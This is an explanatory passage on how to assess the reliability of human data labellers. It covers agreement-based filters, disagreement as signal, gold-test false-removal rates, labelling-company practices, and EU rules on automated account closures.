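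The researchers ranked everyone separately by average kappa, MACE and CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest-scoring people from each ranking. Since most people are honest, removing nobody correctly classifies 85% of the people in the first dataset and 81% in the second. In the survey, no method beat that, however many people it removed. In the safety data, kappa and MACE did slightly better when they removed 2% to 4% of people, while CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

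The filters often removed honest people who disagreed. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of people, because above that every method moved the average ratings further from those of the honest group. Five percent is about six people in the safety data and ten in the survey, so even a filter that removed only spammers would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in the safety data and 30 of the 40 in the survey.

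Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's. The few who stood out were less random than honest people because they kept giving the same answer. In simulations, all three methods caught spammers who clicked at random but mostly missed those who always chose the most common answer. Somebody who marks every response "not misleading" will agree with the company's results table 90% of the time. Kappa did no better than CrowdTruth in the simulation, although it should help here because it is exactly 0 between a person who always gives the same answer and one who doesn't.

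The safety and survey results may not apply to tasks with clear right answers, where dissent is more often a mistake. Fleisig and colleagues cite an earlier study in which CrowdTruth identified spammers with 88% accuracy. MACE's competence estimates also tracked people's true accuracy better than simple agreement did. The "known" spammers were themselves identified using attention checks and other records, so some of them may have been honest.

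### Disagreement as information

*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (Balayn and Bozzon, 2019) describes three kinds of people who depart from the majority: spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret the material differently. Balayn and Bozzon applied CrowdTruth to ratings of how toxic Wikipedia comments were, with about ten ratings per comment. When they reduced the five-point scale to toxic or not toxic, CrowdTruth identified spammers well but did not separate people who made occasional mistakes from people who interpreted the comments differently. On the original scale, its scores for workers were much further from the researchers' own assessments.

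Even after spammers were removed, only 10.5% of workers always agreed with the majority, and about half disagreed with it around 15% of the time.

Highlighted words can show what two people were looking at when they disagreed. In HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines posts on which the workers split between "hateful" and "offensive". It measures the overlap between two workers as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one of them highlighted. If each highlights four words and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

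Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3 in the words they highlighted, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of these people seem to have noticed the same words but drawn the line between offence and hatred in different places, much as E does with omissions.

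The evidence is limited because an inattentive worker might also highlight the obvious slur and then click the wrong label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three workers per post are too few to tell a lasting difference in thresholds from noise.

### Reliable panels of unreliable labellers

The average of several labellers' grades can be reliable even when their individual grades are not. Schmidt and colleagues had 46 people grade how useful documents were for answering a query, on a scale from 0 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha for single grades was 0.57, below the level Krippendorff considered reliable. But each document had at least three grades, and the reliability of their average was 0.80.

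The Spearman–Brown formula, which earlier predicted how well averages of a child's behaviour agree, predicts this improvement too:

3 × 0.57 / (1 + 2 × 0.57) ≈ 0.80

By the same formula, reaching 0.90 would take seven people per document. As with AI graders, averaging does not remove mistakes that everyone shares.

The 0.80 therefore supports claims about documents, but not about whether any one grader is careful. It also makes finding weak graders less urgent. Schmidt and colleagues' quality-control team excluded one person, and restoring that person's grades changed the study's main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

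### Weighting labellers

An analyst can give some people's labels more weight instead of removing anyone. Huang and colleagues did this with the comparisons of AI responses that developers use to train models. They estimated each labeller's reliability with a Dawid–Skene model whose possible labels were "first response better", "second response better" and "tie". They then trained AI models mainly on comparisons where reliable labellers agreed, so a 3–2 vote counted for less than a 5–0 vote.

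They tried two base models, three training methods and two datasets, and measured the results in three ways. Weighting raised the score in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. In one typical case, a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

Part of the gain may come from dropping doubtful comparisons. The researchers left ties out of training, and the share of comparisons that counted as ties rose from 12% to 29% in one dataset. Dropping the comparisons that labellers had said they were least sure about, on its own, brought the Llama model to 45.2%, about half of the improvement. A higher win rate on Arena-Hard also means only that its AI grader picked the model's responses more often.

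These results support using the weights in training, but they are weak evidence of how reliable any particular person is. In the dataset with real labeller identities, the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very little, so the model had almost no data on them. The other dataset didn't record who gave which label, so Huang and colleagues grouped the labels by their position in the file and treated each position as a labeller. The six positions received scores from 0.48 to 0.70, and training still improved even though these scores didn't describe real people.

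### Comparing labellers with themselves

Another approach is to check whether a person's labels are consistent with each other, most simply by showing them the same item twice. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents software that combines a labeller's agreement with others and agreement with their own earlier labels, and lets the user choose how much each counts.

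In a project on Chinese news that used the software, replacing one low-scoring labeller raised average agreement from 0.396 to 0.465. This doesn't by itself show that quality improved, because removing the person who agrees least with the others will nearly always raise agreement. If the company dropped E from the original panel, the average kappa between labellers would rise from 0.60 to 0.76, but none of the remaining labellers would be marking omissions.

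In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) look for inconsistent labellers without asking anyone to label the same comment twice. They show a language model ten comments with one person's labels, "offensive" or "not offensive", and have it predict that person's other labels. If the predictions are poor, they treat the person as inconsistent. One labeller they identified this way had marked a friendly remark about former students as offensive and a comment containing a racial slur as not offensive.

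The method and CrowdTruth flag quite different people. Dutta and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists as the number of people on both divided by the number on either. Lists from different language models had an overlap of at least 0.60, while their overlap with CrowdTruth's list was 0.35 to 0.40 in one dataset and 0.16 to 0.20 in the other. Self-consistency therefore seems to provide information that agreement with others doesn't. But the threshold that Dutta and colleagues favoured removed about 30% of labellers in one dataset and 45% in the other, which is a lot of people to call unreliable based on ten examples each. They acknowledge that the language model may be biased, and that the method can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency.

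Labellers may also be hard to predict partly because their labels are unusual. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual people's labels on 46 datasets. The algorithms did worse on people who disagreed more with others, while the number of labels a person had provided made no significant difference. The study didn't include ARTICLE's method, but if the same pattern holds there, ARTICLE's check still partly penalizes people for disagreeing, which it was meant to avoid.

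Repeated items don't have that problem, though they have another. Somebody who always clicks "not misleading" is perfectly consistent.

### Telling error from disagreement

No single check separates a careless labeller from a careful one with a different threshold, but three together usually can.

| Labeller | Same item again | Reason for the label | Clear-cut items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Often changes | Vague or irrelevant | Fails many |
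| Always gives one answer | Never changes | Vague or irrelevant | Fails those with the other answer |
| Makes occasional slips | Usually corrects the slip | Withdraws the label | Passes nearly all |
| Uses a different threshold | Rarely changes | Points to something in the response | Passes nearly all |

The repeats should be mixed in with new work some weeks later, and should include responses on which the labeller disagreed with the others. Three such responses are too few, because if E had been tossing a coin, there would still be a 1 in 8 chance of marking responses 4, 5 and 6 misleading again. With ten disputed responses, the chance of repeating every mark by coin toss is about 1 in 1,000.

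Asking labellers for a reason takes longer but gives the manager something to check. If E writes that response 5 recommends a drug without mentioning its main side effect, anyone can open response 5 and see whether that's true. Labellers who are asked weeks later may invent a reason, so it is better to ask for a few words, or for highlighted text as in HateXplain, when they label the response.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend test questions with unambiguous answers, along with records such as how long a person spends on each item. The company's test questions should include plenty of plainly false responses as well as plainly sound ones, because a person who always clicks "not misleading" will pass every sound one. They should exclude borderline responses such as 4 to 6, which would test whether a labeller shares the manager's threshold.

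The person who sets the reference answers can also be wrong. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that one observer, such as a senior doctor, makes no errors, because that assumption distorts everyone else's estimated error rates. If the company's expert misses 20 of 100 misleading responses, a labeller who finds all 100 will appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

If E passes the clear-cut items, marks the disputed responses the same way again and gives reasons that check out, the remaining question is whether an omission counts as misleading. The company has to decide this and write the answer into the instructions, because counting votes can't settle it. If omissions count, the other four labellers missed responses 4 to 6. Otherwise, E marked three responses too many and can stop once somebody explains the rule.

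## Using quality scores to decide a labeller's pay or work

If the manager drops E, E loses income over a disagreement about omissions. Labelling companies use gold items, reviewers' scores and agreement rates to make decisions like this about thousands of people.

### Rules for getting and keeping work

Research projects often publish their exact rules for accepting workers and their answers. *TIQA* (2026), a study of how well AI-generated images render text, required workers to mark at least eight of ten examples correctly before they could start. The researchers then accepted a batch of answers only if the worker got a control question right. If one question decides a batch, a worker who is right 90% of the time has one batch in ten rejected. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), a project on tagging personal details in text, required a quality score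 of at least 85% to join, and a review team kept checking the work after that.

Other projects judge labellers by how often they agree with each other. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that several prolific workers were labelling Reddit posts without reading them. The researchers removed the labels of anyone who matched the majority less than 25% of the time. Later they offered work only to people who had labelled at least 20 posts and matched the majority at least half the time. Most of the posts were neither for nor against Brexit, so someone who always clicked "neither" could easily have qualified.

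A grader can also be a program. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), GPT-4o screened for low-quality submissions, and a researcher read the rest for spammers it had missed. The project barred the workers identified by either check, about 6% of the total, from future tasks. Reading the rest would not reveal honest workers whom GPT-4o had wrongly flagged.

Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that crowdwork platforms pay contractors for each task, and only if the client rates the work positively.

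Evidence from inside labelling companies is patchier. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, assessed a centre in the Philippines run by the labelling company Appen (Fairwork, 2025) and, separately, Sama, which labels data in Kenya and Uganda (Fairwork, 2025). AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and for its competitors. The table separates what companies confirmed or Fairwork found from what individual workers reported.

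| Company | Company practice | Individual workers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Appen | Sets output and quality targets. Repeated failure leads to an improvement programme and possibly dismissal. | Bonuses for meeting targets are very hard to earn. |
| Sama | Software sets daily targets from the team's average. Errors by the labelling software don't count against workers. | Contract renewal depends on performance scores, and missed targets can bring formal warnings. |
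| Outlier | Checks identity, monitors behaviour, and investigates flagged accounts. | One worker lost an account and received no pay or proper explanation. |

Appen lists its performance measures in employment contracts and explains in its slides for new staff how to appeal against a quality audit. In its privacy notice, it rules out automated decisions about performance. The Outlier contractor, who was in India, received an email about a policy breach but no proper reply to questions about it.

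These accounts don't show how common the problems are. Fairwork received survey responses from 129 of about 1,400 Appen workers. One in five respondents reported struggling to meet targets and being reprimanded for missing them. At Sama, Fairwork interviewed 32 people because the company refused a site visit and a staff survey. Neither sample was meant to be representative. Nobody can judge the suspension in India without Outlier's records, and Outlier didn't answer the reporters' specific questions. However, two workers on different continents independently said that on some projects Outlier paid nothing for tasks that ran past the time limit.

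### How often a gold test removes the wrong people

Suppose a company gives each labeller 20 gold items and closes the account of anyone who gets fewer than 17 right. That is a pass mark of 85%, as in the project on personal details. If a labeller has the same chance *p* of getting each item right, the chance of getting exactly *k* right is

C(20, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>20−k</sup>

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 20. For a labeller who is right 90% of the time, the chances of getting 17, 18, 19 and 20 right are 19.0%, 28.5%, 27.0% and 12.2%. They add up to 86.7%, so this labeller fails 13% of the time. A labeller who is right 80% of the time passes 41% of the time.

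If 900 of 1,000 labellers are right 90% of the time and the other 100 are right 80% of the time, the test removes about 120 of the good labellers and 59 of the weak ones. About two thirds of the people who lose their accounts are good at the job. The test removes a larger share of the weak labellers, but more good labellers lose their accounts because there are nine times as many of them.

The company could use 100 gold items with a pass mark of 85. It could also retest anyone who fails, using 20 new items, and remove only those who fail again. A third option is to remove anyone who scores 13 or less and have an expert check 100 ordinary marks by each labeller who scores 14 to 16. The company would then remove any of these labellers with fewer than 85 marks right.

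| Rule | Good labellers removed | Weak labellers removed | Share of removals who are good | Marks checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items | 120 | 59 | 67% | 20,000 |
| 100 items | 36 | 87 | 29% | 100,000 |
| Second test | 16 | 35 | 31% | 23,600 |
| Review band | 7 | 52 | 12% | 36,800 |

The longer test catches the most weak labellers but costs five times as much. The second test is cheap but lets 65 of the 100 weak labellers keep working. The review band does well because the expert spends time on the doubtful cases.

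Frequent testing brings the problem back. If the company repeated the 20-item test every month and removed people the first time they failed, only 18% of the good labellers would last a year.

All of this assumes that the gold answers are right. Suppose three of the 20 items are true responses that leave out something important, and the person who wrote the gold answers marked them as fine. E marks all three as misleading, so E must get all of the other 17 right to pass. If E is right 90% of the time on those, E's chance of passing is 0.9<sup>17</sup>, or 17%.

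A longer test makes this worse. In a 100-item test with 15 such items, E would have to get all 85 others right, which would happen about once in 7,700 attempts. If a second 20-item test has the same fault, E fails both 69% of the time. A reviewer who works from the same key will confirm the mistake. The company can look for faulty items by checking which ones people get wrong despite doing well on the rest, but this won't help E if most labellers share the key-writer's view.

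### Telling fraud from lack of skill

Companies have good reasons to close some accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook selling verified accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Pay depends on the country, so someone in Kenya may work through an account registered in Canada and split the money with its owner. They hide this by using an internet connection that appears to come from a Canadian home. One man said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Such claims are hard to verify because the trade is full of scams, and one seller took $100 from the reporters without handing over an account.

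Some labellers also let a language model do the work, so a client paying for human judgement doesn't get it. The vendors that supplied labels for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences between AI responses, took several measures to prevent this. In the running example, careless marks would lead the engineer to rewrite good responses and leave misleading ones alone. A model trained on bad labels can also learn the mistakes in them.

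Gold items are a poor way to detect traded accounts, so detecting fraud requires different evidence from detecting a lack of skill. A skilled person using someone else's account may pass every test, while an account's rightful owner may fail because the work is too hard.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents that don't match the person working | A traded account | An outdated document, or relatives sharing an account |
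| Answers that arrive faster than anyone could read | Unread or automated work | A faulty timer |
| The same text or scores on unrelated items | Copied or automated answers | Instructions that encourage stock phrases |
| Wrong answers on clear gold items | Lack of skill or attention | Unclear instructions or a faulty key |
| Frequent disagreement with others | Very little by itself | A different threshold, or harder items |

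*PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI-generated videos obey physics, removed labellers only when several signals looked abnormal together. It never removed anyone for disagreement alone or speed alone. A fast labeller may be careful, and the counter that recorded how often people played each video sometimes failed.

If two signals independently flag 10% of honest labellers each, only 1% of honest labellers will trigger both. The figure will be higher if the signals are related, for example if experienced labellers are both faster and stricter. *PhyGround* still removed 107 of 459 labellers, or 23%. Fleisig and colleagues recommended removing fewer than 5% when filtering by agreement on subjective tasks. *PhyGround* used more evidence and its questions have clearer answers, but the number of removals doesn't show how many of the 107 deserved to be removed.

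*SLVMEval* (2026), which asked workers to compare long videos, flagged those who were consistently among the fastest 10% on a task. Some workers will always be in the fastest 10%, even if everyone is careful, so the researchers also checked for wrong answers on easy cases and manually reviewed workers flagged by several indicators. They excluded 227 workers.

Labellers' written reasons also help in judging their work. Reviewers for *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harmful AI-generated images, considered whether a flagged labeller had left substantive comments and whether the inconsistencies had a reasonable explanation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a collection of human preferences, asked people to justify their choices and mainly responded to poor work with more guidance, though it removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks.

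### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies from letting software alone make decisions that significantly affect a person. It allows exceptions, such as when a contract makes the automation necessary, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. The regulation protects freelancers as well as employees, and applies to companies based in the EU and to foreign companies that monitor people there.

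In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million under these rules. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the fine as the second-largest under European privacy law. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The case covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. A labelling platform whose software closed accounts at a gold score below 85% would be doing something very similar.

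The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. By a worker's first working day, the platform must explain the main factors its automated systems use, how much each counts, and the grounds for closing an account or refusing pay.

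If an automated system contributed to such a decision, the worker must receive written reasons by the day it takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it can't. The directive also limits how platforms can look for fraud. They may not identify a worker by comparing a face scan with a database of other people's scans, or process workers' private conversations. Breaches of the rules on automated systems can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

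These rules on automated systems also protect the self-employed, but the right to reasons and review excludes some people who sell to consumers through online marketplaces. The rules cover work done in the EU, online or in person, wherever the platform is based. An Outlier contractor in Portugal would probably qualify, but Appen's staff in the Philippines would not. The company in the running example may not count as a platform, because it hires labellers for its own needs rather than supplying their work to customers.

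Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, count eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports union warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law, though under its own terms the directive is not a valid reason to reduce protection. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so a labeller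 in Germany still has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

Neither law sets a maximum error rate. A manager could look at a score of 16 out of 20, approve the closure and give "below 85%" as the reason. That might meet the formal requirements even though most of the people removed this way would be good labellers.

### A fairer procedure

The manager in the example could start by giving labellers clear instructions before they begin. These should state whether omissions count as misleading, that the work includes gold items, and what happens after a low score.

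Next, the manager should check that the score works for this purpose. A second expert can answer the gold items without seeing the key, and the company can drop any the experts disagree on. An expert should then re-mark some ordinary responses by high and low scorers to see whether the low scorers make more mistakes. Everyone should answer the same gold items, or items of known difficulty, so that nobody loses points for receiving a harder batch.

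A low score should lead to a review by someone who reads the labeller's work, asks for their reasons, and can overrule the score. Training or easier tasks may solve a lack of skill, and the company should still pay for work done in good faith. Strong evidence that an account was traded may justify suspending access at once, but the company still needs to tell the labeller what the accusation is and let them answer it.

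Appeals should go to somebody who did not make the original decision and who can correct the gold answer as well as that decision. Labellers can already challenge bad ratings at Translated, one of the vendors for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and Appen allows five working days to contest a dismissal. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing.

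If E's appeal shows that a gold answer was wrong, the company should rescore everyone who answered that item, including people who lost work and never appealed.
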